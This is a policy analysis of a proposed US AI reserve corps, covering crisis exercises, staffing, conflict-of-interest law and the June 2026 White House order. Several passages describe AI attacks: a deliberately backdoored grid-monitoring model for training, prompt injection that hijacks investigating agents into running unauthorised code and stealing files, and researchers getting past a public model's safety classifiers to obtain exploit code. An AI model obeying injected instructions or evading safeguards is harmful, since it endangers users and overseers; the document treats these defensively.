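Former officials warned O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination. Their members come from many institutions, have rarely worked together and may not know who is in charge. The proposed remedy is regular joint training, perhaps twice a year, with technical simulations of a crisis and a debriefing for the agencies involved. To reduce travel, the office could hold the exercises alongside major AI conferences.

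Holding both of the year's exercises at conferences would make attendance easier, but it would not test whether reservists can leave work at short notice and whether their employers will release them, as an exercise should, because they would already be in the city. A conference centre is also a bad place to handle classified material. It would be better to hold one exercise a year at a conference and begin the other with an unexpected telephone call.

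The second exercise, about the suspect AI system on the power grid, could work as follows. Beforehand, a small team takes an openly published model, trains it to watch a simulated network for intrusions and hides a backdoor in it, so the team knows the right answer. On a Tuesday morning, the office calls 40 reservists and asks each to start within 48 hours, with their employer's agreement. It records everyone's reply but brings in only the first 12 who can come, to keep the cost down.

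In the exercise, an official from the Department of Energy is in charge. Reservists investigate and make recommendations, but only that official may order a shutdown. On the first afternoon, someone playing an FBI agent asks two reservists to drop their work and copy the model for a criminal investigation. They should refer the request to the Energy official. If they comply, or spend an hour arguing about it, the organisers have found a weakness in the chain of command.

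The organisers give the reservists invented logs, a copy of the model, and its training history with one week removed. The reservists see no real grid data and no company's weights, so employees of rival AI companies can work together. Those with clearances also get a mock intelligence report containing a hint about the trigger. They have to turn the hint into test inputs for their uncleared colleagues without revealing its source.

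The organisers could measure five things.

| Measure | How to take it | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The share of the 40 who could start within 48 hours | The list is out of date, or employers have not really agreed |
| Access | Hours from arrival to a working account and a copy of the model | Passes and computers were not ready |
| Diagnosis | Hours until the team finds the trigger, and the number of wrong causes it reports with confidence | The office has recruited the wrong skills |
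| Understanding | The official writes down the team's recommendation and its main doubt, and the team checks them | The briefings are too technical, or the official needs training |
| Handover | The number of tests that the second shift repeats by mistake | The first shift kept poor notes |

In some years the organisers should plant no backdoor and make the system go quiet for an ordinary reason, such as a change in its data format. Otherwise the reservists will learn to expect a backdoor every time and will eventually report one that doesn't exist. The debriefing should also produce a list of repairs, each with a named official and a date, and the next exercise should begin by checking that they were made.

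### How many would come

A reserve of 300 people could produce a surprisingly small team. The percentages below are illustrative because real figures are not yet available from any AI reserve. The first column covers an incident at a small developer, and the second covers one centred on one of the largest AI companies.

| | Small developer | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 300 | 300 |
| Have a current clearance (80%) | 240 | 240 |
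| Have the right skill for the incident (60% of those) | 144 | 144 |
| Have no disqualifying conflict of interest | 72 (half) | 36 (a quarter) |
| Released by their employers | 36 (half) | 9 (a quarter) |

In the better case, a quarter of the cleared and qualified reservists turn up. This is not especially pessimistic, since 29% of fully checked clinicians started work under England's recall scheme.

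The last two shares would tend to fall together because the same incident can reduce both. Suppose investigators suspect a hidden fault in a large company's best model. The company's employees cannot judge it impartially, and former employees may still own stock. People at rival companies also have a conflict, since their stock may rise if the model has to be withdrawn. Meanwhile, the company wants all its safety engineers working on the fault, its rivals are checking their own models for it, and firms that built products on the model need their specialists to keep those products running. A planner who allowed for the extra conflicts but expected employers to release people as readily as usual would count on 18 people and get nine.

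Nine people working without days off can keep three on duty around the clock. The grid scenario requires six of the eight skill categories, so some shifts would lack a skill the investigation needed.

Clearing everyone on the list would raise the lower figure only from 9 to 11. Recruiting more people of the same kind would work, but the reserve would need 1,200 members to supply 36 in the bad case. Changing where the members come from would cost less. If half of the 144 qualified reservists worked for universities and non-profits with no stake in the company, and both ordinary shares of one half still applied to them, they would supply 18 people, and the other 72 would supply four or five. The office would then have about 22 people without enrolling anyone extra.

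Recruiters should therefore record each reservist's employer and shareholdings as carefully as their skills. The office could repeat the calculation every few months for each of the largest AI companies. If only two reservists were free of conflicts of interest with one of them, the office could next recruit people who have no ties to that company.

### Too few experts, reluctant employers and outdated skills

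One objection to the corps is that too few experts exist to fill it. Earlier programmes were small. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, from the same institute as the corps proposal, reports that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year and that the U.S. Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort. The Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. If that pool shrank to under 1% of its size, as the list for California's Health Corps did in 2020, about 310 people would remain. That would fill a reserve of 300, but the Tech Force mainly seeks people early in their careers, and few of them could lead an investigation.

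A reserve draws on experts who already work for someone else, so it doesn't increase their number, and planners could easily count the same person twice. It can still stop federal agencies from competing with one another for the same few evaluators during a crisis. The shortage is therefore a good reason to keep the corps small and run it from one place, rather than to reject it.

Employers' reluctance is a more serious problem. Job protection would oblige a company to release its employee but not to top up their pay, and an engineer who hopes for promotion may hesitate to leave against a manager's wishes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest offering employers tax incentives, modest payments, public recognition, and the chance for selected staff to gain security clearances and crisis experience. A frontier AI company is unlikely to care much about a small tax break, but it might value the clearances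 more, because cleared staff can discuss threats to the company with intelligence agencies.

The office could also ask a company with ten reservists to promise only that three of them could leave within two days, and let the company choose which three when the call came. That promise would be easier to keep than one about named individuals, but the government would lose control over whom it got. Some companies may be too eager to take part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company whose model was involved in a crisis would probably want to join the response, since that could limit the damage to its reputation. The office should welcome such a company's engineers as witnesses but keep them off the investigating team.

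Skills go out of date quickly, but this is a bigger problem for a permanent staff than for a reserve. The greater danger is that the office's list of required skills will become outdated. None of the seven crises in the November 2025 proposal required application-layer security, which includes protecting AI assistants from instructions hidden in emails. Four months later, Mahmood described attackers who hijacked AI agents in this way and said they were already exploiting such weaknesses in the private sector. An office that had recruited strictly from the 2025 lists would have had nobody to send. The office should revise its list every year and give members a short practical test at the same time, because an evaluator who has moved into sales may not report the change.

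### What AI agents change

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the technical work that a government would once have needed reservists to do. In the grid case, agents could read months of logs in an afternoon, compare versions of the model, test thousands of possible triggers and write patterns for detecting the same fault elsewhere. A government might reasonably doubt that this work justifies giving 300 people security clearances and training.

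Price (2026) argues in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that governments should preserve human skills in critical work even where AI has improved it. Nobody can predict reliably which jobs AI will take over or when, and a society that stops training people too early may still need them. Price's main example is COBOL, an old programming language that few people still learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running.

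The COBOL example shows what happens when a skill disappears before the system that needs it does. It is less convincing as evidence about agents, which could probably do much of that work today. A stronger reason to keep human specialists for AI incidents is that an incident may make the agents untrustworthy. If investigators suspect a hidden fault in a leading company's model, they cannot rely on agents that run on that model to look for it. They could switch to another company's model, but both models may have been trained on some of the same contaminated data.

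Intruders may also attack the agents during the investigation, for example by writing instructions into logs they expect an agent to read. Mahmood cites research in which attackers made agents run unauthorised code, steal sensitive files and send convincing fraudulent messages to a victim's contacts. An investigating agent with access to a model's weights would be an attractive target. Reservists could reduce the risk by giving each agent only the files it needs, cutting it off from the internet and having a person read a sample of the raw logs.

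Federal agencies may not have suitable AI agents ready. In March 2026, Mahmood reported that some agencies were delaying or abandoning plans for agents because they had no clear security standards, and that secure computing for classified work was scarce. An agency that had not approved an agent for its network before an incident would probably spend the first few days without one.

Other tasks need a person because someone has to answer for the result. A government can dismiss an official, prosecute one or question one under oath, and none of these does much good with an agent. In the grid case, at least five decisions belong to people:

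- whether to switch the system off, and in which region first
- whether the evidence is strong enough to tell the president that a foreign state planted the backdoor
- which agents and people may see the weights and the intelligence
- whether to make the developer hand over records that it wants to keep secret
- whether the repaired system is safe enough to return to service

Permanent officials would make most of these decisions, but they would need specialists to tell them how far to trust the technical findings. A reservist who signs a statement that the backdoor is gone needs more experience than running the tests requires, because he or she has to understand how the agents searched for it, what they did not try and how often they have been wrong before.

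With agents, the corps therefore needs fewer people to run tests and more who can plan an investigation, check the agents' work and explain it to an official at any hour. A team of nine might then be enough for some incidents that would otherwise have required 36 people. But AI companies would be least willing to release these experienced people, who are also likely to own the most company shares. The office could add an exercise in which one of the agents gives a confident wrong answer, and measure how long the reservists take to notice.

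## Conflicts of interest when reservists work for AI companies

Many of the people best able to investigate a failed AI model work for its developer or a rival, and often own shares in one of them. A conflict of interest exists when official work could affect the finances of a reservist or the reservist's employer. US law makes it a crime to do such work knowingly, even if the reservist's findings are honest and correct. The reservist can avoid the problem by standing aside from the matter (recusal), or the agency can sometimes grant written permission to do the work anyway (a waiver).

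### What the law forbids

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter that they know affects their finances. The effect has to be direct and predictable. The ban covers recommendations, advice and investigation as well as decisions, so an agency cannot avoid it by calling a reservist an adviser.

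The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), a guide for agencies' ethics officials, explains that an official's conflicts of interest can arise from the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job, as well as from the official's own. This applies even if the employer is a non-profit or the job is unpaid, so researchers at universities and small evaluation groups can have conflicts too. If an official's spouse works for an AI company but owns no shares in it, the official only has to avoid matters that would affect the spouse's own job, pay or benefits.

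According to FEDweek, the ethics office told agencies that employees who own stock in a company may not work on a matter that affects it, even if the share price is unlikely to change.

Under a separate impartiality regulation, an official who left a company within the past year should not work on a matter in which that company is a party if a reasonable person would doubt the official's fairness. The agency can authorise exceptions.

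Other criminal laws bar regular federal employees from accepting outside pay for their government work or representing a company before the government. Both the payer and the employee can go to prison for breaking the pay rule. After leaving, employees can never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on, such as an investigation of one company. According to the Institute for Law & AI report, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers go further and tell researchers that they could not work on the same matter at all after returning to the university. The law mainly restricts contact with officials, but such cautious advice could put researchers off serving.

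### What special government employee status changes

Before someone starts work as a special government employee (SGE), the agency has to estimate in good faith that the person will serve no more than 130 days in a 365-day period. Most of the Department of Defense's experts and consultants have this status, according to the department's *Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2024).

| Rule | Regular employee | Special government employee |
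|---|---|---|
| Work that affects one's own or one's employer's finances | Forbidden without an exemption or waiver | The same |
| Outside pay for government work | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Representing others before the government while serving | Forbidden in most matters that concern the government | Forbidden in specific cases the person has worked on and, after more than 60 days' service in a year, in other specific cases before the same agency |
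| Representing others after leaving | Permanently forbidden in specific cases the person worked on | The same |
| Outside pay for teaching, speaking and writing | Restricted | Less restricted |

The status allows an AI company to keep paying an engineer's salary while she serves, but she still cannot investigate that company.

The limit of 130 days is about six months of five-day weeks. If a reservist spends ten days a year on exercises, that leaves 120 for an incident. If an agency knows from the start that a repair will take her nine months full-time, it cannot honestly estimate 130 days and would have to appoint her as a regular employee. Her company could then no longer pay her for the work. Travel and earlier government service complicate the count, and the Office of Government Ethics issued advice on both in October 2024.

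### Why shares in AI companies are hard to exempt or sell

Technology companies pay many employees partly in restricted stock units. These are promises of shares that vest (become the employee's property) in instalments, usually on the condition that the employee stays. Under the ethics rules, the potential conflict begins when the employee receives the units or stock options, even if none has vested.

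Federal rules exempt some small shareholdings, but only if the shares trade on a US exchange. Shares in a private AI company do not qualify, however little they are worth. Restricted stock units and options do not qualify even at a listed company, because they are not yet shares. An engineer with $5,000 of ordinary shares in a listed company might therefore be allowed to work on a matter that a colleague with $5,000 of unvested units has to stay out of.

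Selling is difficult too. A private company may limit when its employees can sell and to whom. Employees normally cannot sell unvested units, so they have to give them up or persuade the company to vest them early. For a regular government employee, early vesting may count as illegal outside pay. A special government employee is exempt from that ban, but a payment of more than $10,000 can still require two years of recusal from the company's cases unless the company was following an existing policy or practice. *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, an older guide from the ethics office, explains that officials who sell to comply with the rules can sometimes defer capital gains tax. Tax law does not offer this relief to special government employees.

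Even if an engineer sold all her shares in the company she works for, the law would still treat its financial interests as hers because she is an employee. Selling is therefore mainly useful for former employees and for reservists who own shares in a company other than their employer.

A 2026 Justice Department opinion made longer service easier. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* concluded that an employee's stock units could keep vesting during a year's unpaid leave from a large listed company to join the U.S. Tech Force, if the company had awarded them before the government service and treated other kinds of leave similarly. MeriTalk reported that an adviser at the federal personnel office called the opinion binding on the executive branch. It also reported that the Tech Force's partners included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

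The opinion has limits that matter for an AI reserve. It does not cover the more complicated pay of top executives or the units that start-ups give their staff. It also assumes that employees will stand aside from anything affecting their own company, so an engineer can keep her shares but cannot investigate the company that issued them.

The sums can be large enough to influence a careful person. An engineer who holds $2 million in shares and units would lose $100,000 if a damaging report cut the company's value by 5%. That is more than seven months' pay at the 2025 limit for government experts.

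### One engineer and three investigations

Suppose this engineer works for Company A, an AI developer, and joins the reserve as a special government employee. A state uses Company A's model to direct ambulances, and the model has started sending them to the wrong addresses. The reserve asks her to find out why.

Section 208 bars her both because she owns part of A and because she works there. The result would matter a great deal to A, which might owe compensation and lose other customers if its training process caused the fault, but might owe nothing if the state had entered its addresses in a new format. As A's employee, she could still answer investigators' questions and explain the logs, but she could not serve as an investigator.

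Now suppose the faulty model belongs to Company B, a rival in which she owns nothing. She still has to consider whether the investigation would affect A. If A is the only other supplier and the state plans to drop B should its model be at fault, A would probably gain a contract, so she should stand aside. If a dozen companies could win the work, the gain to A may be too uncertain to count. An ethics official would have to decide this quickly, perhaps before anyone knew how serious the fault was.

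In the third case, a federal agency's fraud detector has failed. The agency built it from an openly published model and used nothing from A or B. The engineer can probably investigate, as long as nobody else whose finances count as hers has a stake in it. But if the team later had to recommend a replacement and A wanted to sell one, she would have to leave before that discussion began.

The financial rules do not cover every reason to doubt her judgement.

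| Concern | A's model | B's model | The agency's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | She may reveal A's methods to rivals on the team | She may learn B's methods and then return to A | The records may be private, but there are few commercial secrets |
| Loyalty | She may not want to blame her colleagues | She may be too quick to blame a rival, or too gentle if B's staff might investigate A next | She has little reason to favour anyone |
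| Future employment | A harsh report could damage her career at A | She may want to work for B one day | She may want a permanent job at the agency |

If she starts negotiating for a job at B, section 208 treats B's financial interests as her own and she has to leave the case, but privately hoping to work there does not have that effect. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' trade secrets without authorisation. That might stop her from copying B's training code, but she would still remember which of B's experiments had failed, and A could save months by not repeating them.

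### Technology executives in Detachment 201

The US Army faced some of these problems in June 2025 when it created Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit for technology executives. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) named the first four members. Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth were the technology chiefs of the data-analysis company Palantir and of Meta, Kevin Weil ran products at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had also worked at OpenAI, was advising the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They joined as lieutenant colonels to advise senior leaders part-time. Officers usually reach that rank well into the second decade of their careers, according to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*.

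Critics quickly pointed out that the officers had a financial stake in companies that sold, or wanted to sell, technology to the armed forces. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves from DoD Business Dealings* (Military.com, 2025) states the concern in its headline. Army spokesperson Steve Warren replied that the four were "not making acquisition decisions" and not senior decision-makers.

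That reply did not settle the legal question, because section 208 also covers advice. The Week reported that the officers were expected to advise the Army on buying more commercial technology. A watchdog, the Democracy Defenders Fund, asked the Defense Department to investigate whether the appointments broke conflict-of-interest laws. The group worried that the officers might influence contracts or pass inside information to their companies, according to Briefly's *Tech execs from companies chasing defense contracts are now Army officers*.

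The Army later described stronger safeguards. In January 2026 its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar could not deal with any AI programme as a reservist but had been very helpful on talent management. In June, another spokesperson said that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their finances. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), members also file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, lawyers review each task, and members may not help choose suppliers.

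The unit gained three more members that month: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research arm. They signed eight-year contracts and must serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*. The Army was still reviewing their financial disclosures and had not yet given them assignments.

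The safeguards announced in 2026 match the law much better than the Army's first reply did, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they work. The Army says the first four officers' advice influenced initiatives on munitions supply-chain data, industrial investment, autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but it has not said publicly which officer advised on which subject. Since Palantir sells data-analysis software, it would be useful to know whether Sankar worked on the munitions data. The Army could publish a list of each officer's tasks and recusals without revealing details of their finances.

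Sankar can recuse himself from AI work and still be useful to the Army, which wants advice on many other problems. An AI reserve would call up a specialist for one skill, so a recusal that broad would leave the specialist with nothing to do. A delay like the three newest officers' wait for assignments would be an even bigger problem during an emergency. An AI reserve should review its members' finances when they join and update the records at least every few months.

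### Recusal and waivers

Recusal is the most reliable remedy for a financial conflict because the conflicted reservist takes no part in the matter. It also excludes the most expertise. If a company's model fails, the investigation loses everyone who works for that company and probably some of the best people at its rivals.

Recusal also depends on someone noticing the conflict. A company may sell a product under its own name that runs on A's model, so an engineer from A might not realise at first that she is investigating her employer. The reserve's office should keep a list of companies each reservist must avoid, and check which models a system uses before assigning anyone. If the investigation later leads to A's model, the engineer should hand over her notes and leave, and someone else should repeat any test that could have favoured A.

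A waiver lets the agency use a reservist's expertise but leaves the financial interest in place. Under the general test, the agency must find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. That would be hard to show for an engineer with $2 million in A's shares. The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C—Individual Waivers* sets out an easier test for members of official advisory committees, under which the agency can decide that its need for someone's services outweighs the potential conflict. A reservist who searches a model for faults would not normally serve on such a committee, so the easier test would not apply.

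Agencies generally consider a waiver only when no exemption applies and neither recusal nor selling the asset is reasonable. O'Brien and colleagues expect waiver decisions for AI specialists to depend on the facts of each case. A blanket waiver before an emergency is therefore unattractive, because an official cannot weigh a conflict without knowing which company's model has failed. The agency could still prepare most of the paperwork in advance, including an up-to-date list of the reservist's shares, and add the incident details later.

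If Congress wanted a more flexible rule for a reserve, it could allow short waivers for urgent containment. For 48 hours, a company's engineer might help shut down copies of the company's model under supervision, but have no part in finding the cause. The risk would be lower because the company would usually want the harm to stop too, but the engineer could still destroy evidence or leave a profitable service running. Another person should therefore save the logs first and approve each step. Congress could also require the agency to publish every waiver within a few days, leaving out only classified details. In early December, the rules for the reserve that the White House ordered in June 2026 were reportedly still unfinished.

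### Information barriers, mixed teams and disclosure

An information barrier keeps certain people away from particular files, meetings or decisions. If an engineer from Company A helped investigate Company B, she could write tests for university researchers to run on B's model inside a government building. She would see the results but not B's weights, training code or customer list. This would protect most of B's secrets but slow the investigation, because she could not look inside the model herself to follow up an odd result.

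A barrier does not remove a financial conflict, so section 208 still bars the engineer from taking a substantial part in the investigation of B if it would directly affect A. The barrier also has to continue after she goes home, which is difficult if she works for the government on weekdays and answers A's messages in the evening. The agency could require her to stay off competing projects at A for a few months. A company might refuse this condition for a leading researcher, so the agency should settle it when the person joins the reserve.

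Drawing a team from several employers makes it harder for one company to steer the findings. Researchers from a rival company or a university might notice if staff from the model's developer ran only the tests the model was likely to pass. But adding independent people does not make it legal for the developer's engineer to take part. Rivals may also share the developer's interests. If a fault came from a training method that every large developer used, their employees might all prefer to blame the customer. At least some of the team should therefore come from outside the industry.

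The reserve loses little expertise by requiring disclosure, as long as reservists complete the forms before an incident. Disclosure lets an ethics official find a conflict and choose another remedy, though it does not prevent a biased investigation by itself. The forms can also miss non-financial conflicts, such as a close friendship with the engineer who trained the model. The official could ask about those in a short interview when an incident begins. Publishing every reservist's finances would allow more scrutiny, but some specialists would refuse to join if they had to reveal their wealth. A public summary of conflicts and recusals seems a better compromise.

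### Later contracts, outside experts and officials

A company might lend staff to an investigation and then profit from their recommendations. Suppose engineers from Company B advise a state to replace Company A's ambulance system, and B then offers to sell it a new one. Even if the advice was sound, A and the public would have reason to distrust it. The government could bar B from the replacement contract for two years. B might then refuse to lend anyone, so the ban should cover only that system and its direct replacements. A ban on all government AI contracts would drive away the large companies whose staff the reserve needs most.

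Academics and former company staff can fill some of the gaps, but neither group is necessarily independent. A university may receive money from the company under investigation, and a professor may consult for it or own its shares. The reserve should ask about all three, and about any students the company pays. Academics may also know little about how the company trains and runs its models, so they would need its staff to explain the system.

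Former staff know more about that, but they often keep vested shares. Unvested units stop being a conflict once the employee forfeits them. Someone who left two years ago and owns nothing in the company would be a good choice on financial grounds, and the one-year impartiality rule would no longer apply. However, their knowledge might be out of date, and a bitter departure could create a bias that financial disclosure forms would not show.

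Permanent officials should make the final decisions because they are accountable to the government and have no company to return to. This prevents a reservist from ordering a shutdown or closing an investigation to suit an employer. Almost no expertise is lost if the official has good advisers, but a conflicted adviser's work may still be unlawful or biased. The reserve should therefore give the official a second technical opinion from a different person.

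### Different rules for contractors

An agency can also buy specialists' time from a company. US ethics rules for individuals depend mainly on whether they are government employees, as Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design* explains. Contractors' staff are generally outside section 208, so owning shares in their own company does not create the same legal problem. The contracting company is instead subject to rules on organisational conflicts of interest, which are meant to stop it from gaining an unfair advantage in later contracts or influencing the government's purchases.

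If the government paid company A to investigate A's own ambulance system, the conflict would be obvious, and the agency should refuse to sign the contract. Less obvious conflicts are more dangerous. For example, a small evaluation firm might have no ties to A but employ three investigators who used to work there and still own shares in A. The firm itself would have no conflict, but those investigators could lose money if they found a fault.

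An agency can reduce this risk by writing stricter terms into a standing contract. The terms can require a financial disclosure from every person assigned to an incident, let the agency reject anyone with a conflict, and bar the firm from selling services to A until the investigation ends. They would make contractors slower to assemble and perhaps more expensive, but without them the agency could bypass the criminal rules for employees by paying people as contractors instead.

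### How strict the rules should be

The best argument for looser rules is that an investigation may fail without the developer's own engineers. They know which data the company used, which shortcuts it took and which odd behaviours it saw in testing. If an AI system is sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, people could die while outsiders work this out. Very strict rules could also make an investigation less independent in practice, because outsiders who did not understand the system would have to accept whatever the company told them.

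Looser rules carry a different danger, which is that even an honest investigator may favor her employer. An engineer from A might believe that the state's address data is to blame and spend the first three days checking it. She might choose tests that A already uses, which would probably miss any fault that A had missed before. She might also describe a serious flaw as a rare event. If her report then cleared A, the same fault could remain in other cities' ambulance systems. The public would also have good reason to doubt her report even if it were accurate.

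The case for strict conflict-of-interest rules seems stronger when investigators are deciding who or what caused the harm, while the case for using staff from the company under investigation is stronger when responders need facts or have to stop the harm quickly. An agency can get most of the benefit of both by having the company's engineers explain the system and hand over records as company witnesses, while people with no stake in the company choose the tests and write the findings. To limit the company's control over the evidence, investigators should copy the original logs before its engineers start work, ask two of the engineers the same questions separately, and repeat any test that appears to clear the company.

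## The AI reserve ordered by the White House in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which sets policy on how the US military and intelligence agencies adopt and secure AI. One sentence in it orders the creation of an AI reserve. A week later, before any reserve existed, the government responded to a report about one model's safeguards by imposing controls that kept two leading AI models offline for 18 days. By early December, officials had drafted a recruitment page for the reserve, published it by mistake and deleted it, and they were still writing the conflict-of-interest rules.

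### The order

Section 5(b) of the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) makes the director of the federal personnel office (OPM) responsible for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of specialists from outside government. The director had 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" it. The director must coordinate with the homeland security secretary and consult the defence and energy secretaries, the head of national intelligence and several White House advisers.

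One planning meeting on 2 October would arguably have met the duty to initiate efforts, and the order sets no date for enrolling the first reservist. It also leaves open how many people the reserve should have, whether they need security clearances, who pays them, who can activate them and what happens when their employers are involved. O'Brien and colleagues had discussed all of these questions seven months earlier.

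The comparison of four possible hosts did not include OPM. OPM knows the hiring rules better than any other agency and can create a new Schedule A category itself. But it does not test AI models or respond to emergencies, so it would have to rely on other agencies to judge candidates' skills and run exercises.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", although its orders never use the term. The definition covers preparing for, detecting, analysing, repairing and recovering from a loss of performance or data in an AI system, whether from a malfunction or an attack. The suspect system on the power grid would fit this definition, but a model that works properly while someone uses it to plan a biological attack probably would not.

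The reserve has the much broader purpose of supporting federal work on "AI national security issues, as needed". That could include responding to a stolen model or a jailbreak, but also giving routine advice on which AI systems to buy. The clause comes from a part of the memorandum about building capacity to adopt AI, between an instruction to hire more technical staff and one to train existing staff. Regular advisory work would help reservists get to know the agencies, but advice on purchases would create the same conflicts of interest that critics saw in the Army's Detachment 201.

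The memorandum also requires defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include joint exercises in attacking models and help with vetting staff. The National Security Agency (NSA) and others must propose standard methods for testing AI systems. Reservists could train in those exercises and learn those methods before an emergency.

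A third part could make recruitment harder because it requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In March 2026 the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on their military use (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The order does not settle whether employees of a company in such a dispute could join the reserve, or whether the company would release them.

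### No budget and no law

The memorandum provides no money for the reserve, and officials must carry out its orders "subject to the availability of appropriations". Americans for Responsible Innovation has criticised the reserve's lack of both funding and a basis in law.

A small reserve could go ahead despite the lack of money. Clearances and a small office would cost a few million dollars a year, which agencies could probably find in their existing budgets. It would be harder to pay reservists through a long emergency or to buy enough computing power to test a frontier model thoroughly.

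The lack of a law matters more, because the next president could cancel the reserve as easily as NSPM-11 rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security. A memorandum also can't give reservists the right to return to their private-sector jobs, which members of the National Disaster Medical System have by law.

### The recruitment page

On 1 December 2026, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment page at scout.gov. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots before the page disappeared, according to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026). An OPM spokesperson told the newspaper that staff had published the draft in error but that it reflected the president's order. The table compares the order with the reported details of the draft.

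| Question | NSPM-11 | Draft page and officials' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | AI specialists from outside government | Private-sector technology workers who are US citizens with security clearances |
| Whom they would help | Federal agencies working on AI national security issues | The Defense Department, during emergencies |
| Legal status | Open | Probably special government employees |
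| Pay | Open | Apparently none |
| Conflicts of interest | Open | No advice on matters tied to a volunteer's own employer; OPM still working on the rules with ethics officials |
| Size and activation | Open | Not reported |

The volunteers would keep their ordinary jobs. According to the wording Dagens quotes, they would explain to senior officials when the most capable models can be trusted, when they cannot, and what that means for critical systems. This advisory role covers judging what a model can do, one of the four tasks that O'Brien and colleagues give their specialists. But finding a backdoor or repairing a model requires days of technical work with access to the system, and volunteers who expected to give advice by telephone might not be able to leave their jobs for that long.

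If the clearance requirement means that applicants must already hold a clearance, OPM could start quickly but would recruit mainly from defence contractors, research centres and former officials. If it means that the government will sponsor applicants, someone who applied in December 2026 might not have a Top Secret clearance until around August 2027, at the current pace for contractors.

Unpaid special government employees who keep their company salaries seem similar to the unpaid experts agencies can already appoint. That existing power may be how OPM hopes to build the reserve without a new law. Dan Meyer, a partner at the law firm Tully Rinckey, told The Washington Sun that such arrangements had been tried before and were "difficult". Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, DOGE, used the same employment status and attracted heavy scrutiny over ethics.

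Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists objected for a different reason, arguing that outside advisers were only a "band aid" and that agencies needed skilled staff of their own. The administration has pushed thousands of full-time technology workers out of federal jobs, and the main cybersecurity agency alone lost more than a thousand employees, Dagens reports. Her objection is persuasive because a reserve of 300 could not replace a thousand people who worked there every day.

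### What the Tech Force shows about recruitment

The U.S. Tech Force, which OPM also runs, provides the best recent evidence on federal technology recruitment. It had brought in about 500 engineers by 17 November 2026, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). That was half its first goal, and about one hire for every 70 people who expressed interest in its first month. Some of the others may still be in the hiring process, so the final share could be higher.

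Five hundred recruits would be plenty for a reserve, but the Tech Force offers two years of full-time work and mainly recruits people early in their careers. A reserve needs experienced investigators who will leave other jobs at short notice. OPM lists the tax service and the departments of housing and transportation among the Tech Force's partners, as well as Energy and Homeland Security, so many of its engineers will modernise ordinary government systems and may never examine a frontier model.

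Recruiting for the reserve could be easier in one respect, because senior engineers can volunteer without resigning or taking two years' leave. Mahmood says that pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make people sell their shares put technologists off government work. On-call volunteers largely avoid the pay cut, but they still have to wait for a clearance, and their shares may exclude them from the incidents they understand best.

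The Tech Force may be most useful to the reserve when its first members leave. By then they will know how an agency works, and some will hold clearances. If OPM asked them to join the reserve as they left, it would have the kind of former officials that the Senate's cyber reserve bills were meant to recruit, with much more recent technical experience than many potential members of that cyber reserve. Those who went on to AI companies would gain the specialist skills they now lack, but they would also have conflicts of interest.

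### Two models offline for 18 days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests.

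Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

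Accounts of the next morning differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government's demand came without warning. Both articles report a 90-minute deadline. A source at Anthropic said officials set it in a 1 p.m. call without explaining the threat.

Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company now needed government approval before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

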